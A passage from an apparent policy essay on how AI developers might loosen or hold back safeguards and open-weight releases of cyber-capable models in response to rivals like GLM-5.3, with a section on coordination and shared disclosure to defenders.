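A better clause would apply to one task at a time. GLM-5.3 might justify easier access to Mythos 5's help with finding flaws, but not with exploiting them, where GLM-5.3 is well behind by Z.ai's own scores. An outside tester such as CAISI, which published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, could confirm the comparison. The clause should also cover only changes that the developer can reverse. A company that loosens a classifier on its own servers can tighten it again if the rival's model turns out weaker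 than it looked.

### Coordination

Developers can also try to lower q. If four of the five rivals in the example agreed to wait six months, the chance of a competing release would fall from 92 percent to 39 percent. Even with no preparation, the gain from waiting would rise from −9.6 to about 6.2, so the agreement would be worth having even without the fifth rival.

An agreement between developers to hold back their models would be hard to arrange. Competition law restricts such agreements, so a government or an independent body might have to set the terms. The developers are also in different countries, and an American rule might have little effect on what Z.ai publishes in Beijing. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open-source models, but according to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework reportedly doesn't cover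 them so far.

A smaller agreement may be more realistic. Developers could tell one another and the main software makers when they plan to publish weights, share the software flaws their models have found, and give the same defenders early access. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that at least one Chinese developer accepts a closed period for safety. If several companies extended their closed periods together, maintainers would have longer to patch the worst flaws before any of the models came out.
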